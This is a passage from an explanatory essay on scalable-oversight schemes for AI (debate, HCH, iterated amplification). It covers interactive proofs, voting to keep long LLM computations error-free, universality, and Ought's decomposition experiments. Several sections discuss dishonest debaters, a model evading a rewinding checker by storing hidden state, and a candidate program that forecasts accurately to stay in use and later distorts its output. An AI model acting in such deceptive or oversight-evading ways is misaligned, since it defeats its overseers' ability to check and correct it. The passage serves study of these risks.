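
A time limit solves this. If the question is what state the machine is in at step 1,000,000, every chain of questions ends at step 0, so the only consistent answer is the correct one, A. The strategy for EXP works this way. However, a machine that would stop one step after the limit looks the same as one that never stops.

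Debates that use pointers to very large objects raise a similar question, because a dishonest debater might try to keep the argument going forever. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, told a reader that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial in the length of the question. The debaters may have to do unlimited work to prepare, but a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than it would have done anyway.

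### Human judgement as a black box

Nobody knows the rule a person follows to decide which of two essays is better, so theorists treat her judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models an AI's task as a Turing machine that can query such an oracle. The machine's table of instructions represents a plan in ordinary language, and each query represents asking a human one question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same model and aims to solve many kinds of problem with few queries.

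In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted "prover" until she is convinced or catches it in a lie. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

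The most famous theorem about such proofs fails this test. It states that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). If 1 means true and 0 means false, these formulas give the usual results, but they also accept other numbers, such as 17. The checker can use these other numbers to catch lies. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree on at most ten values, so if the checker picks one of a million values at random, a prover with the wrong polynomial will almost certainly fail.

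A person can answer any real question encoded in 0s and 1s, but can't judge a string containing a 17, because it doesn't encode a question. A cleverer proof couldn't prove the theorem in general either, because the theorem is false with a random oracle.

Debate doesn't have this problem. The two models still choose moves in turn, and the judge consults the oracle about the final position. The Turing machine strategies for HCH also still work, provided each question to the oracle is short enough for one member to read. When the machine consults the oracle, the member at that step does so too, and the rest of the argument doesn't change. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, if queries to human judgement are enough to judge a computation correctly, a suitable debate can judge it with a constant number of queries, however long the computation is.

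But relativising is only a minimum requirement. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits. AI systems also have hunches they can't fully explain, and a single shared oracle doesn't capture the limits of those hunches.

Debate also assumes that one of the two models is telling the truth. Chen and colleagues wanted to drop that assumption and go back to a single prover. This can't work for every computation, because if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the checker has to check them all. So they looked at robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

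The mediator from the beginning shows the difference. It claims that most of 1,000 people support its statement and gives a yes or no for each. If only 300 do, it must have falsified at least 201 answers, and a checker who looks at 20 answers at random has about a 99% chance of finding a false one. If 499 do, two false answers are enough, and the checker would have to look at about 680 answers for a 90% chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a human, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help with careless errors, but much less with errors that most people share.

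Spot checks only work if the prover has to fix all its answers before the checker reveals which ones it will examine. Guan and colleagues achieve this by rewinding the model. The checker saves the model's state, asks one question, and restores the saved state before asking the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This is the same idea as questioning separate copies in cross-examination. Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't rewind.

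The method was tested on computations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls. The checker typically made about 76 calls and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. At the largest size, the checker needed an eighth of the time direct evaluation took, excluding a one-time preparation step. Below about seven million calls, direct evaluation was faster. The oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels, so the experiment tested how much computation the protocol needs and involved no human judgement.

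## Keeping a long computation free of error

Hubinger's theorems assume that the copies never make mistakes. Real people and models do, and even rare mistakes add up in a long computation. Voting among copies can fix this with a modest amount of extra work, as long as the copies don't all make the same mistakes. In 2025 a research team used voting to get a small language model through more than a million steps of a puzzle without an error, though they had told the model which method to follow.

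### How small errors add up

If a member gets each step right with probability p and errors are independent, all T steps succeed with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%, and the chance of completing 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for task length. At per-step accuracy p, the longest task that succeeds with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An even chance of success allows 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain that would hardly show on a test of single questions makes the feasible task ten times longer. An even chance of completing a million steps without error requires an error rate below about one in 1.5 million.

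Some computations tolerate mistakes better than others. If a member misjudges two essays during a merge sort, the ranking may come out slightly wrong but still be useful. A Turing machine has little tolerance for mistakes, because the next member receives the wrong symbol or state and cannot tell that it is wrong.

Branching trees have the same weakness. If a member needs ten correct answers and each copy is right 99% of the time, she gets all ten only 90% of the time. In iterated amplification, training would then give the next model that 10% failure rate, and ten of its answers would all be correct only 37% of the time.

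Members can also fail by misbehaving. Suppose a person is trustworthy except on one day in a million. The tree described earlier, with 1.1 billion members who each think for a day, would contain about 1,100 untrustworthy ones.

### Voting on every step

Reliability amplification means combining members who are usually reliable into a group that is more reliable than any of them. The simplest way is to give three members the same step and take the majority answer. If each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Rigorous work on majority votes goes back to Condorcet in 1785, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

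Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule that spends extra votes only where they are needed. The system keeps asking fresh copies until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three matching answers settle a step immediately, and a disagreement leads to more votes. In the worst case all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The correct answer then wins with probability

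P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any series of votes that ends with the correct answer k votes ahead, and swap every vote. The swapped series ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more correct votes than the swapped one, and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the correct answer wins. At 99% accuracy, the odds are 99 to 1 for k = 1, about 970,000 to 1 for k = 3, and about 96 million to 1 for k = 4.

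All T steps succeed with probability Pᵀ. For 1,048,575 steps at 99% accuracy, k = 3 gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, and k = 4 gives about 99%. Raising k by one allows a run 99 times as long at the same risk, so the k needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Less accurate members need a larger lead. The formula gives these values for a 95% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error:

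| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

Voting takes this little computation only because the copies vote after every step. If each copy worked through 1,000 steps before voting, at 99% accuracy per step, only about one copy in 23,000 would get the whole block right, and the system would need several of these to agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes. This is a reason to divide work into very small pieces even when one copy could do a larger piece alone.

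### When copies make the same mistake

The formula assumes that every copy has the same chance of being right on every step, and that their errors are independent. An average accuracy of 99% doesn't guarantee either. If copies are right only 40% of the time on one particular step, the vote with k = 4 gets that step right only 16% of the time, and a larger k lowers that further. One such step is enough to ruin a run of a million steps. Some inputs may also mislead every copy in the same way, and voting doesn't protect against those errors.

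Voting also requires members to agree on what counts as the same answer, which is easy for a symbol on a tape but hard for a transit plan. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each member picks one at random. If members can't recognise one another's good answers, voting can't reduce the risk of choosing the bad one below 1%.

To answer an open-ended question, three members can talk for a while, each propose an answer, and then mark every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If one member is working against the others, this helps only if the two honest members are better than chance at recognising good proposals, and it may fail if the dishonest member is much cleverer than they are. The discussion also uses time the members could have spent on the question, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable.

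Long plans are harder still. Three members may choose three different opening moves because each has a different plan in mind. If the vote selects one member's move and she later fails, the other two may not know how to continue. They would need to agree on a shared plan first, which voting on one move at a time doesn't produce.

### Language models as Turing machines

The first experiments in which language models simulated universal machines avoided random errors by turning the randomness off. A model with a limited input length has no equivalent of Turing's endless tape. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) supplied one by adding an external memory to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B.

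In each cycle, simple software puts the scanned symbol into a prompt for the machine's current state. The model replies with what to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next, and the software updates the memory. The simulated machine is a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. One state treats both symbols alike, so there are 29 cases instead of 30. Schuurmans tested them all, and the model answered every one correctly. With randomness off, the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so it can run any program for as long as the memory lasts.

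As in a tree with pointers, a member supplies the rules and software does the storage. So few situations can arise that someone can check them all in advance, so no vote is needed. The same check would work for members who run a small universal machine and leave their pointers closed, if their replies never vary. But Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, the prompts had to be very terse, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

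One weakness of this result is that the software that reads the model's replies does part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed that software. They treated the text as a queue: the model reads the symbols at the front, its output goes to the back, and the first symbol drops off. They proved that 2,027 rules of this kind are enough to simulate the same 15-state machine. They then wrote a single standing instruction that made another Google model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, apply every rule correctly.

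The simulation is slow because the queue moves in only one direction, so the simulated machine has to pass symbols around it many times to move the other way. By the paper's formulas, when the queue holds 100 symbols, one move to the left takes 200 calls to the model and one move to the right takes about 980,000. The result answers a question about what is possible in principle, but the method is too slow for practical use.

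### Why models fail on long puzzles

Models in ordinary use make random errors, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about what the models' failures on long tasks meant. Much of the dispute concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,023 for ten.

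*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and others, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle. These models are trained to write out long working before they answer. According to Meyerson and colleagues, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. Many readers took this as evidence about whether such models can reason at all.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had a sound plan but failed to execute it. The models had followed the right procedure for many moves before making a mistake. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that requires no planning. A dictionary pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

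When the models had to answer directly, without writing out any working, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even the largest models tested this way, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, became less accurate when the history contained errors.

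For a single model in a long conversation, pᵀ can be too optimistic because p falls after a mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and removing old turns from the conversation helped the others. A tree has an advantage because each step goes to a fresh member who doesn't see a record of past mistakes, although she may still inherit a wrong total.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out their working, several large models could not get past six. These were the leading models of mid-2025, and the researchers acknowledge that adding numbers is far simpler than most real work. They also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, such as online shopping, and judged that in between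 20% and 48% of the failures on three benchmarks, earlier mistakes appeared to have led to later ones.

One of their results seems to be evidence against reliability amplification. They had a mid-sized model, Gemma3 12B, answer each turn many times without writing out its reasoning, and took the majority answer. This helped only slightly, and much less than using the same amount of text for written reasoning. A likely explanation is that the answers weren't independent. They were all based on the same conversation, including any errors in it, and the model may make the same mistake each time on a calculation that is too hard to do without written steps.

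### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues designed their system to avoid those problems. They set it the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and gave every move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each copy saw the rules, the previous move, the current position and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
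- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Each copy could write out its working, and then had to give the next move and the resulting position. Copies voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead. This took at least three replies per move, so the whole run needed at least 3.1 million.

Ordinary software also discarded suspicious replies before they counted as votes. It rejected any reply longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and any in the wrong format, including positions that didn't list every disk exactly once. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. The errors in long replies often came from confused, circular reasoning.

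The system made every move correctly. The first few votes settled nearly all the steps, as the formula predicts. The team had chosen k = 3 by measuring the model's accuracy on a sample of steps and calculating the lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to receive three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

The errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary check, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, but a sample of this size can easily miss a few unusually hard steps among a million. If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. The number was much higher when the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. Discarding such replies removed some of the shared errors.

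One step still needed 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong replies printed in the paper, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead. It also wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The correct answer won, but Meyerson and colleagues see this step as a reason to look for better ways to make errors independent, such as rewording the prompt for each voter.

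### Following a program and finding one

The million-step run shows that a system of small, fallible members can follow a given program for a very long time, but not that the members can find the program themselves. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt to separate execution from what they call insight. They note that language models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. But the puzzle is famous, and its solution is easy to look up.

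A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the same puzzle and gives the usual defence, that the aim is to test whether a system built on language models can keep reasoning correctly over many steps. That is a fair reason, but the puzzle makes the test easier than most real work because every step has one right answer under the given strategy, and the researchers knew all the answers in advance. They could therefore measure p and choose k before starting.

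Meyerson and colleagues also report an early experiment in which the members had to find the steps themselves. Some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. Further copies solved the smallest problems, and the system combined the results by voting. With enough votes, the system got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above the accuracy of a single copy.

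This is some evidence that voting can help members choose a decomposition as well as carry it out. But multiplication has well-known methods that the model could have learned in training, and anyone can check the result with a calculator. For a new transit system, the members would have to work out which questions to ask, and they could choose the wrong questions even if they answered them all correctly.

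## Why running any program is not solving any problem

A clerk who has never seen a chessboard can play strong chess if someone gives her the code of a chess engine. She follows the instructions one at a time and, after some years, arrives at a good move. Without the code, her ability to follow any program doesn't help her choose a move. The constructions with tapes and pointers make a tree of members universal only in the sense that it can run any program it is given. Christiano's proposal needs more than this, and people still dispute whether a tree could provide it.

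### Three meanings of "universal"

The clerk has computational universality, the ability to carry out any program given enough time and memory. Capability universality is the ability to become arbitrarily competent by adding more members. A group with this property that started with only the rules of chess would eventually work out how to play well. Epistemic universality means having all the useful knowledge that a given computation contains. Suppose the engine's search shows that capturing a queen loses the game nine moves later, so it plays something else. The clerk carried out every step of that search, but she doesn't know why taking the queen is a mistake.

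In principle, the members could find a chess program by running every possible program, having the candidates play each other, and keeping the winner. But the number of programs doubles with every added bit, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of text. The search also needs a test of success, like winning a chess game. There is no such test for a transit plan, so the members would have to judge the candidate plans themselves, and the tree was supposed to provide that judgement.

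### A core for reasoning

Christiano's case for capability universality starts from a group member who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He asked whether enough copies of her could form arbitrarily smart groups, or whether they would get stuck at some level. If they wouldn't get stuck, those billion questions form what he called a "core" for reasoning. Software could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by looking up her answers in a giant table enough times.

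A similar core already exists for computation. Schuurmans had a language model simulate a universal machine that needs a table of only 29 cases, and software that looks up those cases often enough can run any program. A core for reasoning would also have to cover the decisions that the clerk leaves to whoever wrote her code, such as what to ask next and when to doubt an answer.

If humans are universal, some core must exist, because the table could contain every question a person can put into words in a lifetime, but such a table would be far too large to explain anything. Christiano thought that finding a small core would take a better understanding of intelligence. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about even odds that it would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

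Rohin Shah was fairly optimistic that one human thinking for a very long time could reach what people would now call superhuman performance. But he noted that amplification is harder because the thinking has to fit a particular structure. A person who thinks for a thousand years can build up concepts, while a member of an amplified system who works for a day is limited to what she can learn that day.

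### What a group may never reach

In *Capability amplification*, first posted in 2016, Christiano (2019) tried to describe exactly where a group might get stuck. In his example of successful amplification, a system can't answer "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?", but a person with access to it can. She asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. It replies 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so she can answer that sugar is about six times as soluble.

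A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. A policy is reachable if repeated amplification can lead to it. An obstruction is a way to divide all policies into a lower and an upper group so that no amplification of a policy in the lower group is as good as any policy in the upper group.

Christiano proved that one artificial obstruction exists. In his example, a person's brain contains a random function. Someone reads her a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per second, and she replies 0 or 1. Nobody can predict her reply without reading her the whole string. If each round of amplification lasts 60 seconds, her copies can find the reply to any string of up to 60 digits. The reply to a string of 61 digits is independent of all those replies, so even a billion copies can only guess it.

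How much this matters depends on what the function contains. If it contains only noise, any other noise would work equally well. If it contains details of what people value, Christiano thought the system could manage for a while with simpler aims, such as avoiding terrible outcomes and staying under human control, and learn the details later. The worst case is a function that helps make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose to competitors that have it.

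A more realistic difficulty is writing a textbook on general relativity using people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. Perhaps none of them could come to understand the theory from a day's reading. Many copies would then have to hold the understanding between them, while still writing individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem, though elsewhere he guessed that a tree of a billion copies might get from no calculus to relativity. He also judged capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had described, and thought it better suited to philosophers than to machine learning researchers.

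### A skill that nobody can explain

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a more ordinary obstacle. A translator who learned by reading thousands of French sentences alongside their English versions may translate well without knowing how she does it, and then she can't write down the steps for her copies to follow.

The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" literally means that he put a rabbit to Marie, but as an idiom it means that he stood her up. A translator who reads the whole sentence sees this at once. In a tree where no member sees the whole sentence, one member gets "posé", another gets "lapin", and the English translation may well mention a rabbit. They can correct this if somebody thinks to ask whether "poser un lapin" is an idiom, since dictionaries list it. A dictionary is less help with the tone of a paragraph, or with choosing which of two correct sentences sounds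 better.

Christiano proposed breaking up such tasks anyway and accepted that translation quality would fall. After enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped it would still be good at learning, so it could relearn French from the outside world, including human experts, and store what it learned in its memory.

Under this reply, capability universality no longer requires the system to have every skill its members had, only the ability to work out how to acquire skills. The system then has to rely on outside material, and Christiano acknowledged that this means weighing the benefits against the risks. It also starts out behind any competitor that retained its knowledge of French. Later critics applied the translation argument to corrigibility, which may also be a skill that people can't put into words.

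### Knowing what a program knows

To supervise a powerful model, a tree needs the information the model has. Suppose a model designs a computer with a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control. If the tree's members carry out the model's program step by step, they will produce the same design without learning about the flaw. Christiano wanted an overseer that would know about any such flaw the model could exploit, and he called this property "ascription universality".

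Christiano's definition compares a question-answering system A with an arbitrary computation C. An outsider can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, so she has to ascribe beliefs to it in some other way. If C is a chess program, she might assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it considers a certain position lost. She could also assume that it is trying to play like a human, and infer something else. Since there is no single right method, Christiano required A to do better than the beliefs ascribed to C by any reasonable method.

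"Better" also needs a definition, because even a well-informed forecaster is sometimes further from the truth than a badly informed one. Write 𝔼¹ for A's estimates, 𝔼² for C's, and 𝔼 for those of an outside observer. A dominates C, in the observer's view, if for every quantity X

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

where Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of estimates. For example, suppose a tree expects a new metro line to carry 40,000 passengers a day and a model expects 60,000. If the observer hears both figures and still expects about 40,000, she treats the tree's estimate as already including whatever the model knew. If she moves towards 60,000, she thinks the model has noticed something the tree missed. A is universal if it can dominate every C in this way, with only a little more computing power than C has.

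Some programs should be easy to dominate. If a program predicts well by reasoning from a few rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", members can check the rules against past data and then draw the same conclusions themselves.

An atom-by-atom simulation of a room is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, such as whether Bob is lying. Members can compute the position of every atom without learning any of this. To learn it, they would need to find a hypothesis that connects the atoms to people and their intentions. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis would be about as easy as finding the simulation. He worried most about programs that predict well for reasons nobody can state.

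Under this definition, whether a tree is universal depends on the observer. If an observer knows chemistry and the tree lacks that knowledge, the tree can't be universal to her. So a tree whose members have lost some of their skills could count as universal only to an observer who had lost them too. When a reader asked why anyone should trust such an observer's judgment, Christiano called this a defect of his definition, which he expected to replace.

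A researcher whom Hubinger mentored later tried to rewrite the definition without the word "belief", which Christiano had used about 60 times, not always with the same meaning. The new version uses "action-shaping" information, meaning the intelligible facts in a system's input that help to determine what it does. This is a little more concrete, but applying it requires a theory of which facts caused which actions, and the rewrite leaves that theory open.

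### The Ramanujan problem

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and often could not explain how he had found them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether a tree could have all the knowledge of an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, because later mathematicians have proved most of them. But he saw no reason to think such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

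His main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is more than 50 and less than 500. The numbers below one house, x, add up to the same total as the numbers above it, and the task is to find n and x. This means solving x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of problems. He said he knew as soon as he heard the question that the answer was a continued fraction.

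A commenter on Zhu's post found this less mysterious, because an experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the puzzle reduces to Pell's equation, which every specialist associates with continued fractions. The commenter also cited the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before going to Cambridge. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Ramanujan had even written in a notebook, years before his famous remark about 1729, that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways.

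This weakens the example more than the worry behind it. Even if Ramanujan worked everything out, his speed came from thousands of hours with the same kinds of problem, and a member with only a day can't get that practice. Another commenter disputed Christiano's assumption that a tree would need only a constant multiple of a program's budget to have all the knowledge contained in the program. Members may have to untangle an opaque algorithm and develop new theory to explain why it works, and this work could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the program. The tree could reject any program that its members can't understand within the budget, which is safer but could exclude the most capable programs.

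### Ought's experiments

Ought tested decomposition on people with a game called relay programming. The first player gets an email containing a programming puzzle and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will see. Fresh players continue in the same way until one of them solves the puzzle. One puzzle asked for the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. The researcher who suggested it thought he would probably need a few hours to solve it and wouldn't get far in ten minutes.

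Shah guessed in advance that this puzzle would take players more than 250 hours in total, or 1,500 people, unless one of them could solve it in a single turn. For an easier puzzle, he thought the fifth player might ignore everyone else's notes and work out the answer.

That is close to what happened, according to a player who described the games to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. People spent their turns catching up on the shared document and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Another player sometimes received ten pages of notes that took the whole ten-minute turn to read. They made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step that required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

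The cube puzzle has a short solution. If a program sorts the digits of each cube in ascending order, cubes that are rearrangements of each other give the same result, so the program only has to count matches. The remaining steps are easy to hand out, but somebody has to notice that sorting works before it is clear what the steps are.

In a second experiment, Ought (2020) gave people the decomposition and asked them only to judge its parts. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to undermine them. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

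The final analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable settings for combining judgments, accuracy was 55% for claims alone, 65% when judges also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw both subclaims and quotations. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. With subclaims and quotations, the system rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

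Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and accuracy at full depth fell to 59% or 55% with other settings. Its researchers also said they couldn't tell from the data whether the deeper arguments really did better than the shallower ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the mistakes resemble the translation problem. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Hints about their age were scattered through the review, so anyone who read all of it could tell, but no short quotation was enough to show it. In other cases, two paragraphs of description made it clear that a film was original, though no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help here, but had not yet tried them.

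These results are weak evidence against decomposition in general, because the groups were small and the players had little time to develop good habits. Shah pointed out that Ought deliberately chose very hard tests, so success would have supported a case for safety but failure would prove little. Larger trees may not solve a problem Ought had already identified in its survey of ways to connect workers. Every worker can do her own part sensibly while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees all of it. Workers could inspect a record of the entire tree, but they would have to study that in small pieces too, which requires the same skill they were trying to repair.

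### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In 2022 Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided attack on "problem factorization", his name for the whole approach. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has worked at a company knows how badly people split up intellectual work. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what the business needs works with a lawyer on a contract, and the result is usually worse than what an owner who also knows the law would write alone. Companies have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he didn't think they had solved it.

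Several readers replied that ordinary companies are a poor guide. Wei Dai noted that economists' explanations of inefficient organisations nearly all assume that people have different interests, while the members of a tree are copies who want the same thing. Wentworth answered that sharing a goal doesn't give people the information they need to pursue it. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

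Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours every week negotiating which risks were acceptable. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed to each pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. From the price, everyone could tell how much an outing would cost the others, which they couldn't tell from goodwill alone.

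Shah replied that a tree of AI copies has advantages no company has. Its designers can work out an elaborate protocol once, and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree can also be enormous, with about 2¹⁰⁰ members after 100 rounds of iterated amplification. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said researchers should test it on people as a priority. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

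Nobody in the exchange denied that some problems split well. A person choosing where to buy a house could send one copy to look into each neighbourhood and compare the reports. Factories and competitive markets also divide work successfully. Wentworth claimed that aligning AI involves a great many subproblems, and that the approach would fail if even one of them could not be split.

One engineer who agreed with him explained why design work is so hard to split. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they talk constantly and come to understand it in largely the same way. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change the software, and someone who has been told only about the laser won't think of that. In this engineer's experience, replacing the ten people with a hundred who each have a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

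This seems to be the strongest part of the criticism, because shared interests and good protocols don't remove the difficulty. Before anyone can divide the work sensibly, somebody has to understand how the parts affect each other, and a single member may not be able to learn enough in her allotted time. Pointers let her pass a design along without reading it, but she still has to know which parts to read.

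### Models that call themselves

Language models can now make some of these choices themselves. The copies in the multiplication experiment by Meyerson and colleagues did so on a small scale. The recursive language models of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab go further. Software keeps a long document outside the model, much as a pointer would, and the model writes code to search the document and calls copies of itself on the passages it selects. Zhang and colleagues report that this works on inputs up to about 100 times longer than the model can read at once.

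A model that chooses which passages to open does part of what the relay players found hard. But a long document is easier to split than a design problem, because a copy can usually report the contents of one passage without knowing what is in the others.

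## Harmful computations that no member intends

Members who choose which questions to ask also choose which programs the tree runs, and they may choose a harmful one by mistake. The main argument that such a system could be dangerous even if every member means well has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tree can run any program.
2. Some programs are powerful optimisers with aims that nobody chose.
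3. Members may start one of these programs because it looks useful.
4. No member sees enough of the computation to notice the harm.
5. So a tree of well-meaning members can act against its users.

An optimiser is a program that searches through many options for the one that scores highest by some standard. A chess engine is a harmless example because it only searches for chess moves. The concern is optimisers that search through plans for acting in the real world and score them by a standard the users wouldn't accept.

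### How far the premises hold

A tree of copies can run any program, given enough time and memory, but so can a laptop. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* discusses systems that can run any program even though nobody designed them to, and argues that it is hard to write a useful system without this ability. So the ability isn't much of a warning sign by itself. A tree differs from a laptop in that it is supposed to work out what to run, rather than run what its owner installs.

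The second premise has at least one real example behind it. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the word "daemon" for an optimiser that emerges when strong optimisation acts on a system, and it counts human beings as daemons of natural selection. Selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and it produced people, who want many other things and often use contraception. People also turned out more humane than the process that made them, but the article warns against expecting the same luck from an AI system's optimisation. Nobody knows how common such programs are among those a tree might run. (A model can also pick up harmful aims in training, which is a separate problem.)

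Members could start a harmful program without writing it. Suppose they need traffic forecasts, so they test a million candidate programs on last year's traffic and keep the most accurate. Because the test measures only accuracy, a program that forecasts well in order to stay in use, and will later distort its forecasts for some purpose of its own, would pass as easily as one that will always forecast as well as it can.

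In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah summarised two defences that Christiano suggested against malicious candidates. Members could inspect the candidates and throw out any with hostile goals. Or they could judge beforehand how plausible each candidate is, well enough that a malicious program's predictions would be worse than the tree's own. Both defences assume that the tree has epistemic universality, so that it knows whatever each candidate knows.

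The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because a member in meta-execution who sees only one sentence and a few closed pointers can open the pointers and ask copies to investigate whatever worries her. She may still not recognise the harm when she sees it, just as the clerk who ran the chess engine never learned why taking the queen was a mistake. This is why Christiano wrote in *Towards formalizing universality* that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has epistemic universality.

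So the argument is a sound warning that good intentions aren't enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often a tree would go wrong. That depends on how a harmful program gets started, and Christiano described two ways one could start.

### Patterns that spread through the tree

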